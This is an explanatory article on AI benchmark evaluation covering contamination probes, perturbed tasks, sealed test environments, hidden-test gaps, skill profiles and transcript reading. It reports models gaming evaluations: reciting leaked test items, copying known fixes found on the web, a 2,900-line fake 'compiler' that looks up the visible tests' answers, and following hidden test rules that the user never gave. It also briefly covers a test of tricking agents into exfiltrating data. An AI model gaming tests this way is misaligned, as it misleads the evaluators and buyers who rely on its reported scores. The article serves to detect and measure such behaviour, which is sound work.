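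The researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a question from OpenBookQA, a set of 500 school science questions, about someone saving for a holiday. The model answered it, then wrote more questions with options and correct answers, including one about where fog is likely and one about what predators eat. Of the next 15 questions it wrote, 14 matched the test exactly, and they were in the same order. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it copied a misspelling ("examble") from the original.

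A benchmark item counts as leaked only if the model writes the complete question, all its options or background text, and the reference answer within one generated item. Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase is not a match. For a programming problem, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count. The researchers also excluded the question they had asked and the solved examples in the prompt.

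They ran the probe on four base models and 20 benchmarks. They then took each model's ordinary scores and marked every leaked item as wrong, while still dividing by the full number of items. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. The table shows the four benchmarks where ERNIE leaked most, and the averages over all 20:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
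|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average, leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, while the DeepSeek model loses only 1.5 points. Companies and researchers build their own models on base models like these, so the contamination can spread to products whose developers did not train on benchmark data themselves.

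### How much a leak is worth

Marking every leaked item as wrong is deliberately harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also seen. On HumanEval, 158 of the 164 problems leaked from ERNIE, so the most it could score under this rule was 6 out of 164, or 3.66%, which is what it scored. This score shows how much of the test had leaked but doesn't measure how well ERNIE programs.

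A gentler method is to drop the leaked items and calculate the score on the rest. Let *L* be the share of items that leaked and *S<sub>zero</sub>* the score with those items marked wrong. The score on the remaining items is

$$S_{clean} = \frac{S_{zero}}{1 - L}$$

On GPQA-Main, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, ERNIE scored 59%. It correctly answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead in science seems to come from the leak. The leak mattered less on GSM8K, the school maths problems. ERNIE scored about 92% on the leaked questions and 86% on the others, and its best rival scored 85% on the full set.

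Across all 20 benchmarks, the formula gives ERNIE an average of about 84 and the other three between 78 and 80. ERNIE stays in first place by this method, so its fall to last place depends on the harsh rule.

But 84 is probably too high, because the strict matching rule leaves some leaked items in the "clean" group. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the problem statements, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution. The strict rule therefore treats nearly the whole benchmark as clean, although ERNIE could recite almost every problem with a solution from HumanEval. When Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked even if the model didn't reproduce its answer, ERNIE's average fell to 60.93.

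ERNIE's ability is probably somewhere between 68.55 and 84, and neither score is a good estimate of it. To find out whether it really beats the other three, someone would have to test all four on new questions. The score on the remaining items is still worth publishing, and it is close to the second score Ganhotra asks for, on the cleaner part of a benchmark.

### What the probe gets wrong

The probe can miss contamination in several ways:

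- It doesn't recognise items that a developer reworded or translated before training.
- A model may have learned an answer without reciting the question when the probe runs.
- The length limits differ. The models could write up to 4,096 tokens after each GPQA question but only 256 after each MMLU question, which leaves little room to recite anything. ERNIE's 6.9% on MMLU may therefore be too low.
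- It needs a base model that a tester can run without the usual stopping rules. Most companies offer only the finished chatbot.

A result of 0% therefore doesn't show that the training data was clean, as Qin and colleagues say themselves.

The probe also raises false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the "easier" cases in the first sentence and the "harder" cases in the second. A model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. The probe flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of this test as leaked for each of the four models, including the two with few leaks elsewhere. Qin and colleagues warn against reading these matches as leaks, but they still count the matched items as wrong in their averages. That accounts for about a third of the 1.5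 points that the DeepSeek model lost.

### Changing the task slightly

Benchmark-specific tuning leaves no copied text to find. For example, a developer might ask another model to reword 200 questions from a public science test, then train on the new versions. This is a borderline case because the answers carry over but the wording doesn't, and the strict matching rule would miss it. If the test makes up 20% of a composite index, a 15-point gain on it adds 3 points to the total, which is often enough to change the order of the top models.

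A perturbed variant is a benchmark item changed so that it requires the same skill but has a different answer. Testing a model on such variants can reveal both tuning and contamination. A model with the skill should do about as well on the variant as on the original, while a model that relies on the original should do worse.

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this for coding in MaxxBench, published in October 2026. They started from DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve with precautions against leaks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 active open-source projects. Its writers made up the tasks and never added the solutions to the projects, and the models work without internet access. The scorer checks what the program does, so a solution doesn't have to match a stored one.

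MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. A new version might demand lowercase filenames, for example. Qin and colleagues reran the comparison with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

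Two drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every repeated run of a task gave the same result, the standard error of Kimi's drop would be about 6 points. But the 2.5-point difference between the drops is well within the noise, so the table doesn't show that Kimi's developer tuned harder than DeepSeek's.

It also doesn't show that either developer tuned for DeepSWE. The changed tasks may simply be harder, since an extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong. A tester would see similar drops in both models if that were the case, or if both developers had tuned.

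A control model can separate the two explanations. It has to be a model that can't have trained for DeepSWE, such as one that its developer finished before the benchmark came out. Say the control model falls from 60% to 52%, an invented result. The tester can't just subtract 8 points from Kimi's score, because the same increase in difficulty costs more points in the middle of the scale than near the top. On the logit scale, the control's drop is

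$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.33$$

Kimi's 83.8% corresponds to a logit of 1.64. Subtracting 0.33 leaves 1.32 after rounding, or about 79%, which is the score to expect if the changed tasks were merely harder. Kimi scored 68%, and the 11-point gap would be evidence of tuning or contamination. If the control had fallen from 60% to 43% instead, Kimi's expected score would have been about 72%, leaving a gap of only about 4 points.

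Reading the failures also helps, and it takes less work than running another model. If a model saves its files under the old uppercase names after the task asked for lowercase, it is probably repeating a habit. If it uses lowercase names but makes some unrelated mistake, it more likely failed because the task was harder.

### Models that know the hidden rules

*Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, R40 Research, November 2026) gives more specific evidence from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs that uses hidden tests to check the results. In 23.3% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, as if they had been part of its instructions. The earlier Kimi K3 never did this.

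Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In the first, the model worked on the task normally, and a judge model checked whether it mentioned a hidden rule that it could not have read in its instructions or tool output. In the second, they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions, and the judge checked the list for hidden rules.

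| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. For all four voices, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the same ranges that the hidden tests check.

A single match like that could be an informed guess, since harmony textbooks also give ranges for the four voices. A model that has to produce a list of instructions may also invent plausible ones. The older model's results roughly show how often guesses and judge mistakes produce a match, and the newer model's counts are much higher. The best evidence against guessing comes from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden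 rule. A model that was only guessing would normally drop the guess once the instructions said the opposite.

This matters outside the benchmark because the model may follow rules that its user never gave. In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation. Despite a doubt about the physics, it left the correction out on the grounds that its instructions ruled it out, though the task contained no such instruction. The answer passed the hidden test, so the score does not reflect the problem, but a laboratory with a different procedure could get a wrong result.

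OpenAI had found something similar in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, where models recalled details of the solutions. Testers should therefore look for rules that a model couldn't know, especially in the answers that passed.

### Looking up the answer

A model can also look up the answer while the test is running. The bugs in SWE-bench Pro and similar benchmarks have already been fixed, and a model can often find the fixes on the public web or in the project's history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models, measured this.

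Cursor had an AI agent read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. The agent saw the problem and everything the model did, but not whether the solution passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the model found the corrected code on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the copy of the project's history that came with the task and found the later change that fixed the bug.

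The model didn't always set out to do this. In one task from a related benchmark, it tried to reproduce a bug using the copy of the program installed on the test computer. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The model concluded that the bug had already been fixed and went looking for the fix.

Cursor then ran the tests again in a sealed environment. It deleted the project's history before the model started and restored it only for scoring. It also blocked the internet, except for sites from which software installs standard packages. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores changed as follows:

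| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, which suggests that sealing the environment doesn't make the tasks themselves much harder. Opus 4.6 therefore serves as a control, which the MaxxBench comparison lacks. The control is imperfect because a model that rarely uses the web loses little without it. A newer model may have lost some points because it could no longer read ordinary documentation, which a programmer would also use.

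If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieved fixes, those fixes account for about 55 of its 87 points. Yet it lost only 14 points without access, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks by itself. Transcripts show how often a model used retrieved fixes, but a sealed run is needed to measure how much its score depends on them. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would be the same mistake as treating ERNIE's 3.66% as a measure of its programming ability.

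Sealing the environment can also change how models rank. Cursor published results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the open environment and last in the sealed one, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. A buyer who relied on the open scores would have preferred Composer 2.5, although Opus 4.6 was better at solving the tasks on its own.

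The size of the effect depends on the setup and the model. The models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, and the GPT models generally showed smaller gaps. Cursor used older copies of SWE-bench's test environments, which still included the later history that SWE-bench has since removed. Benchmarks built from private code largely avoid the problem because there is no public fix to find. A score of 87.1% is suspiciously high on a benchmark in which OpenAI found so many broken tasks.

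Even with internet access blocked, a model's score can reflect memory as well as skill, because the model may have seen the fix in training.

### Passing the visible tests only

Even when there is no answer to look up, a model can write a program that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel.

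Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The model sees the first set, which checks every feature separately, and can run it as often as it likes. It never sees the second set, which checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups one at a time, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

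$$\Delta = s_{visible} - s_{hidden}$$

The hidden tests add no new requirements, and for each task there is a reference program that passes both sets.

Nearly all the models passed almost all of the visible tests, so only the hidden tests clearly distinguished them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Larger projects had larger gaps between the two scores. The gap was at most 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines of code, but it reached 100 points for some projects over 25,000 lines, meaning that they passed every visible test and no hidden one. Extra rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap.

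In the most blatant case, the model wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the inputs of the visible tests and looked up the right response to each. A real compiler translates code into instructions for a computer.

A positive gap is not always reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues call it that. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest programmer whose parts don't fit together would also pass the first set and fail the second. The gap alone doesn't distinguish that programmer from the author of the fake compiler, so a person has to read the code to find the cause. The gap is still very useful for finding weaknesses, because a project that fails when people use its features together has a problem whatever the cause.

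The same ambiguity explains why two studies of "reward hacking" seem to disagree. Cursor found that newer, more capable Claude models gained more from shortcuts, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models on SpecBench. Finding a fix on the web takes skill and initiative, so better models do it more. The SpecBench gap is probably due in large part to poor integration, which is less common in better models. A tester who reads that a model "hacks less" needs to know whether the study measured the use of shortcuts or a gap like SpecBench's.

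### Choosing a check

The right check depends on what the tester can get hold of. A buyer with access only to a finished chatbot can write variants of the items and read the answers. A developer can do everything in this table:

| Method | What it needs | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a base model continue past its answer | A base model that runs without stopping rules, and the test items with their answers | Items the model can recite | Reworded items, and items the model learned but doesn't recite |
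| Recalculate the score without the leaked items | Results for each item and a list of leaks | How much the score depends on the leaks found | Leaks that the list doesn't include |
| Look for hidden rules in the reasoning | Readable reasoning, the hidden tests, and an older model to compare | Knowledge of rules that the task never stated | Rules the model follows without mentioning them |
| Change the tasks | Someone to rewrite tasks, solutions and tests, and a control model | Whether the skill carries over to slightly different work | Without a control, whether the new tasks are just harder |
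| Read transcripts of passed items | Complete records of what the model did | Answers that the model looked up or copied | Answers remembered from training, and whether the model needed the shortcut |
| Seal the test environment and rerun | Control of the harness | Points that depend on outside access | Answers remembered from training |
| Add hidden tests that combine features | A full specification and a second set of tests | Programs that work only on the visible tests | Whether the model cheated or made honest mistakes |

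## Finding the cause from individual questions and answers

If checks have ruled out chance, settings and faulty items as the cause of a low score, the model is probably weak at something in that suite. But a developer can't tell from the score what to fix. Wrong answers on a mathematics suite, for example, may come from missing knowledge, calculation mistakes or misunderstood questions, and each needs a different fix. Statistical methods can narrow the search by finding patterns in thousands of right and wrong answers, and reading the answers suggests why those patterns exist. Both only produce hypotheses, which the tester has to check with experiments.

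### Linking questions to skills

Most questions need several skills at once, so the average score over all the questions that need a skill can be misleading. Here are invented results for one model on six questions about train journeys, with a 1 wherever the question needs the skill:

| Question | Adding times | Passing midnight | Reading a timetable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
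| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| **Share right** | **50%** | **0%** | **67%** | |

All three questions the model got wrong crossed midnight, so that alone can explain the failures. The averages make it look mediocre at adding times in general.

Educational testers call the table of ones and zeros a Q-matrix. A cognitive diagnosis model uses the Q-matrix and the record of answers to estimate all the skills together, so that a failure counts mainly against the skill that best explains it. The classic version, DINA, treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks, and assumes that a right answer requires every skill listed for the question. Multidimensional item response theory instead measures each skill on a continuous scale. It extends the method behind Epoch AI's index, which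 gives each model a single capability value, by estimating a separate value for each skill.

Recent work combines the two with a small neural network. The chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\Big(f\big(\alpha_j\,(\theta_i - d_j)\odot q_j\big)\Big)$$

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's list of skill values, each between 0 and 1, and *d<sub>j</sub>* lists how difficult the item is on each skill. The number *α<sub>j</sub>* sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and *q<sub>j</sub>* is the item's row in the Q-matrix. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry, which puts a zero in the entry for each skill the item doesn't require. The network *f* combines the remaining values into one number, and *σ* turns that number into a probability.

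Suppose the train model has skill values of 0.9 for adding times, 0.2 for passing midnight and 0.8 for timetables. If every difficulty is 0.5 and *α* is 1, the network's inputs are (0.4, 0, 0.3) for question 2 and (0.4, −0.3, 0.3) for question 6. The network's weights can't be negative, so a lower skill value never raises the predicted chance of success, and question 6 is predicted to be harder for this model. Software finds the skill values, difficulties and network weights that best fit all the models' answers together.

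The network can also learn whether one skill makes up for another. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a puzzle about people trading books. Models that had mastered both tracking events and tracking objects solved it 74% of the time, models with only one of the two skills 33% or 22%, and models with neither 10%. Another item set a word limit for a dialogue in Urdu, and 97% of the models with only the word-count skill succeeded, compared with 42% of those with only the Urdu skill. Arda and colleagues describe this as a case where either skill is enough, although the word-count skill clearly matters more.

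If two skills always occur together in a test's questions, no calculation can separate their effects. If the train test had no daytime journeys, the columns for adding times and passing midnight would be identical, and the tester would have to write some daytime questions to tell the two skills apart.

### How much a skill profile adds

Zhang, Gong and colleagues built a profile of this kind for mathematics in *Beyond Scores* (April 2026). They tested 41 models on three benchmarks and estimated their ability in 35 skills. Some skills were areas of knowledge, such as geometry, and others were ways of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model proposed the skills and assigned them to the questions. Experts reviewed the whole list of skills and spot-checked a tenth of the assignments.

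They then predicted which unseen questions each model would get right. They scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 from one benchmark to another.

These figures are weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than they seem. Zhang and colleagues compared them with predictions based on each model's overall accuracy, which had an AUC of exactly 0.5. That baseline gives every unseen question the same probability, so it can't rank the questions. Predictions based only on which skills are hard for models in general would also beat it. In SkillEval, Arda and colleagues tested this by giving 200 new models the same average profile before seeing any of their answers, and the AUC was 0.68. After more than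 7,600 answers per model, it was 0.69. The two studies use different questions, so their figures aren't comparable, but the SkillEval result shows that a good AUC needs little information about the individual model.

SkillEval, the larger study, came out in October 2026 and covers 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and instruction following. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the skills each question needs, which produced 13,276 different phrases. Software then merged similar phrases into 100 skills.

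Naming the skills in advance makes the profile repeatable. Arda and colleagues trained their system several times from different random starting points, and each skill's values had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. Another method, which learns its own unnamed dimensions, had a correlation of about 0, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated one run's results to match the other's as closely as possible. That method predicted unseen answers slightly better, but a developer couldn't tell what a given dimension meant or expect to find it again in another run.

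A profile can also show what a round of training changed. Arda and colleagues compared 81 models with versions further trained to follow instructions. Fourteen of the 100 skills differed significantly after correction for the number of skills tested. Eleven improved, mostly those related to following instructions, and three got worse by at most 0.06.

But the SkillEval profile adds little to the subscores that many benchmarks already publish. After the researchers removed the effect of overall accuracy, skill values still correlated at 0.35 with accuracy on unseen questions for the same skill (0.22 with the skill labels shuffled within each benchmark). After they removed the effect of accuracy on the 38 subtasks of the five benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.021. A tester whose suite has sensible subtasks should therefore look at those scores first, and build a skill profile only if the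 subtasks mix skills that need to be measured separately.

The labels can also be wrong, because a person or a model chose them. In SkillEval, 451 questions have the skill label "Quadratic Formula." One is to find the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* when *a* lies between −6 and −2 and *b* between 3 and 5, which doesn't require the formula. A developer who took a low score on this skill to mean trouble with quadratic equations could train the model on the wrong material. In a check with more descriptive skill names, three engineers accepted 652 of 780 question-skill pairs (83.6%). They judged only whether each listed skill was necessary, not whether any were missing.

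Estimates for rare skills can be unreliable even when the labels are right. In the mathematics study, the skills whose estimates agreed poorly with actual accuracy consistently had fewer than ten questions. With nine questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 17 percentage points. Only 19 of the 35 skills had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, the rankings of the models were at least moderately similar on every pair of benchmarks. SkillEval has the same problem, since 36 of its 100 skills have fewer than ten questions. A tester should check how many questions a low estimate is based on before trusting it.

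Profiles also don't carry over to skills that were missing from the training data. Arda and colleagues left out IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and then used the profiles to choose a model for each IFEval question. The chosen models got 41% right, compared with 44% for models chosen at random.

### Concepts inside the model

The Q-matrix depends on someone's judgment of which skills a question needs. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026, first posted in December 2025) instead takes its categories from the model's internal representations.

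While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Many entries respond to one recognisable concept, such as cooking times, and another model writes a label for each entry. For every benchmark question, Bohacek and colleagues record how strongly each concept was active, averaged over the length of the question. The model's score on concept *c* in benchmark *b* is then a weighted average:

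$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score on question *i*, from 0 to 1, and *s<sub>c,i</sub>* is the activation of the concept. In this invented example the concept is "lengths of time":

| Question | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the journey from 22:40 to 01:15? | 0.8 | 0 |
| How long should a two-kilogram chicken roast? | 0.6 | 1 |
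| What do three weekend tickets cost? | 0.1 | 1 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 0 | 1 |

The model got 75% of the questions right, but its score on lengths of time is (0.6 + 0.1) / 1.5, or 47%. The question about Peru doesn't affect this score. The researchers average a concept's scores across benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally.

They demonstrated the method mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with ten benchmarks. The model's weakest concepts included politely refusing a request, historical dates, palindromes and addition. Some of these were already known weaknesses of language models, which is mild support for the method, since it had not been set up to look for them.

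The same activations show which concepts the benchmarks barely test. The researchers add up a concept's activation over a whole benchmark and divide by the average for all concepts, so 1 means average coverage and 0 means the concept never appears. Across the ten benchmarks, English football was among the best-covered concepts, while 314 concepts were missing altogether, including some about regulatory compliance and about an assistant explaining why it needs more information. In another run, compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, so a good score there is very weak evidence of skill in either. Scores alone can't reveal these gaps because they only reflect the questions in the benchmark.

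Most missing concepts don't matter, however. A mathematics test doesn't have to cover football, for example. A judge model considered between 5% and 35% of the concepts in Llama's dictionary relevant to any given benchmark. The researchers asked another model to pick out the missing concepts that a benchmark should have covered, so the quality of that list depends on the model's judgement.

A low score on a concept doesn't always mean that the concept itself is hard for the model. If lengths of time mostly come up in problems with many steps, the model will score low on that concept even if the steps are the real difficulty. Bohacek and colleagues call this the hard-question confound and don't correct for it. A tester can reduce it by scoring a similar model on the same questions, weighted the same way, and looking only at concepts where the first model does worse. The concept labels can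 also be misleading. One weak concept was image contrast in photo editing, although this Llama model handles only text. Bohacek and colleagues found from the underlying examples that descriptions of image editing and Photoshop scripts had triggered it.

The method cannot detect a concept that the model has no representation of, so it suits weaknesses in concepts the model partly represents. It requires access to the model's internals or a good substitute. The researchers found broadly similar themes when they used a different model's dictionary.

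### Grouping questions by which models fail them

FailureScope, which Saban published in June 2026, needs only the pass and fail results of many models. It assumes that if the same models fail two questions, the questions probably require the same skill, even if one is about chemistry and the other about code.

Saban started with the results of 18 models on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks, and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed. Software grouped questions with similar patterns of passes and fails across the 18 models, giving a small extra weight to similar wording. GPT-5.4 then wrote a label for each group after seeing five examples. This produced 25 groups, and about 87% of the groups that the analysis counted contained questions from more than one benchmark.

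To test whether the groups are useful, Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17 and tried to find the missing model's weakest groups with a small number of questions. With 50 questions spread over the groups, the estimated ranking of weaknesses had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Fifty questions chosen at random gave 0.34, and 50 spread evenly over the benchmarks gave 0.64. With 100 questions, spreading them over the benchmarks did just as well as spreading them over the groups, and with 500, other methods did better.

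The left-out model's failures could also be predicted without testing it. The most similar model's results predicted which groups the left-out model would mostly fail with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. Like any predicted score, this can't reveal a weakness that first appears in that model.

The groups are more useful for deciding where to look than for identifying the cause. When a smaller version of GPT-5.4 labelled an earlier set of 15 groups, it chose the same type of failure as the first model for 11 of them. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.25. In all four disagreements, one model attributed the failures to reasoning and the other to missing knowledge, which a developer would fix in different ways. The second model also judged that only 55% of sampled questions fitted their group's label, though 93% did in the arithmetic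 groups.

Models can also fail the same questions because the test is faulty. MBPP consists mostly of basic Python problems, yet Saban's data list 453 of its 500 as failures for all four leading models. A scoring fault is a more likely explanation than these models being unable to write short programs.

 

Another of Saban's experiments found such a fault. It tested whether attackers could trick AI agents into sending data out of a sealed test computer. For one type of attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge model reported success in all 30 attempts, but the computer's log showed no network command in any of them. The agent had only described the malicious script, and the judge model had counted the description as a successful attack.

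### Reading the answers

A group of failed questions becomes useful once someone reads the replies. For an AI agent, this means reading the transcript, the full record of what it saw, wrote and did. The procedure is roughly this:

1. **Sample failed and passed items.** Include a few odd cases, such as very short successes and questions that the model sometimes gets right.
2. **Write down the first thing that went wrong** in each failure, in plain words and without a list of categories.
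3. **Turn the notes into labels.** Give each label a written definition, keep one called "other", and have a second person label some of the same replies.
4. **Count each label among the failures and the passes.**
5. **Write a hypothesis that could turn out wrong.**
6. **Build pairs of items that differ in one feature,** and run the model on both.
7. **Re-test on new items** that played no part in forming the hypothesis.

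Thirty failures are enough to start with. If a cause accounts for 10% of the failures, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of missing it.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to turn notes into a hypothesis. The question "Why did the agent fail?" is too vague to test, but "Did it fail because a tool was missing?" can be tested by looking in the transcript for an error such as "command not found".

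In an example from Dubois and colleagues, an agent did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. The transcripts showed that it sometimes declined a key step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. The low score was therefore partly due to refusals, and more training in hacking would not have fixed it. They first searched for words like "sorry" and "dangerous", but the agents refused in so many different ways that the search missed clear cases. Finding the rest required a language model to read the transcripts.

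Counting labels among the passes as well as the failures helps avoid blaming failures on behaviour that is also common in passes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for predefined types of behaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call. Successful runs had failed tool calls too, but someone who read only the failures would probably have blamed the tools.

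Other labels were more informative. On two benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, which may reflect the test more than the model. Agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking helps, because agents may have more time to check when a task is easy.

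The transcripts also showed differences between failures with the same score. An agent that gives up gets a zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card. The instructions for one benchmark told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even though it had found the information it needed. Training it to find information better would not fix that.

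In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that when a model does the labelling, people check its labels on transcripts that nobody used to write the label definitions, since a definition tends to fit the examples it came from. They also advise against claiming a cause without an experiment.

Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's own policy, eight gave the simulated customer unclear instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average chance that an agent passes the same task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was inevitable because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. The excluded tasks must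 have averaged under 2%, so removing them would have raised the score even if they were not faulty. The researchers' manual check of each task is better evidence of the faults.

Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall pass rate, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline would want to know about this difference, which the pass rate doesn't show.

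### Testing a cause with paired questions

A pair of questions can test a cause if they differ only in the feature under suspicion. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, did this for school maths. Solving a word problem takes two skills, setting up the sum and working it out. They therefore gave models the same problem in four forms:

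| Form | Example | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | Both |
| Sum only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | Working it out |
| Story, with the sum as the answer | The original story; the model should reply 12 × (50/60) | Setting it up |
| Story with letters | Weng earns $*x* an hour and works *y* minutes; the model should reply *x* × (*y*/60) | Setting it up |

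The models were fairly small ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. When they had to answer without writing out any steps, they were much better at setting up the calculation than at doing it. Allowing written steps raised accuracy on the bare calculations by 59 points on average across four models, but by only 7 on the word problems with letters in place of numbers. Poor arithmetic therefore explained most of the low scores on the original problems, which had looked like a sign of poor reasoning. Current models usually reason before they answer, so their main weakness may well be elsewhere, but the test works for any model.

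The study also suggests that scores can fall on perturbed variants because the arithmetic gets harder, as when 30 × 50 becomes 37 × 48 in the same story.

Here is an invented case with three possible causes. A model gets 62 of 100 word problems right, while similar models get about 90. One of the problems is: "A shop receives 37 crates of 48 bottles, and 159 bottles break. How many are left?" The stored answer is 1617. The tester reads 30 failures and finds three kinds of reply:

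- "1607", which looks like a slip in calculation.
- "1935", which is what the model would get if it misread the question and added the broken bottles.
- "1,617 bottles", which is right but in a format that the exact-match scorer rejects.

All three causes are real, but the tester doesn't know which one matters most. Each predicts a different result if the tester changes one thing:

| Change | If calculation is the cause | If misreading is the cause | If format is the cause |
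|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model a calculator | Score rises | Stays low | Stays low |
| Replace the story with "What is 37 × 48 − 159?" | Stays low | Score rises | Stays low |
| Rescore the same replies with a lenient parser | Stays low | Stays low | Score rises |

The tester writes 100 new problems. The model gets 62 right as stories, 65 as stories with a calculator, and 91 as bare sums. Rescoring its original replies with the lenient parser gives 66. The calculator fixed 8 answers and spoiled 5, which could easily be chance (*z* is about 0.8 with the paired formula). Removing the story fixed 32 and spoiled 3 (*z* = 5.6), so misreading is the main cause.

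Removing the story also removes the word "bottles", which the model may then have dropped from its answers, so some of the improvement could come from format. To check, the tester scores both versions with the lenient parser. The stories score 66 and the bare sums 92, so format can't explain this 26-point gap. The 8 bare sums that are still wrong are probably calculation slips, a smaller, separate weakness.

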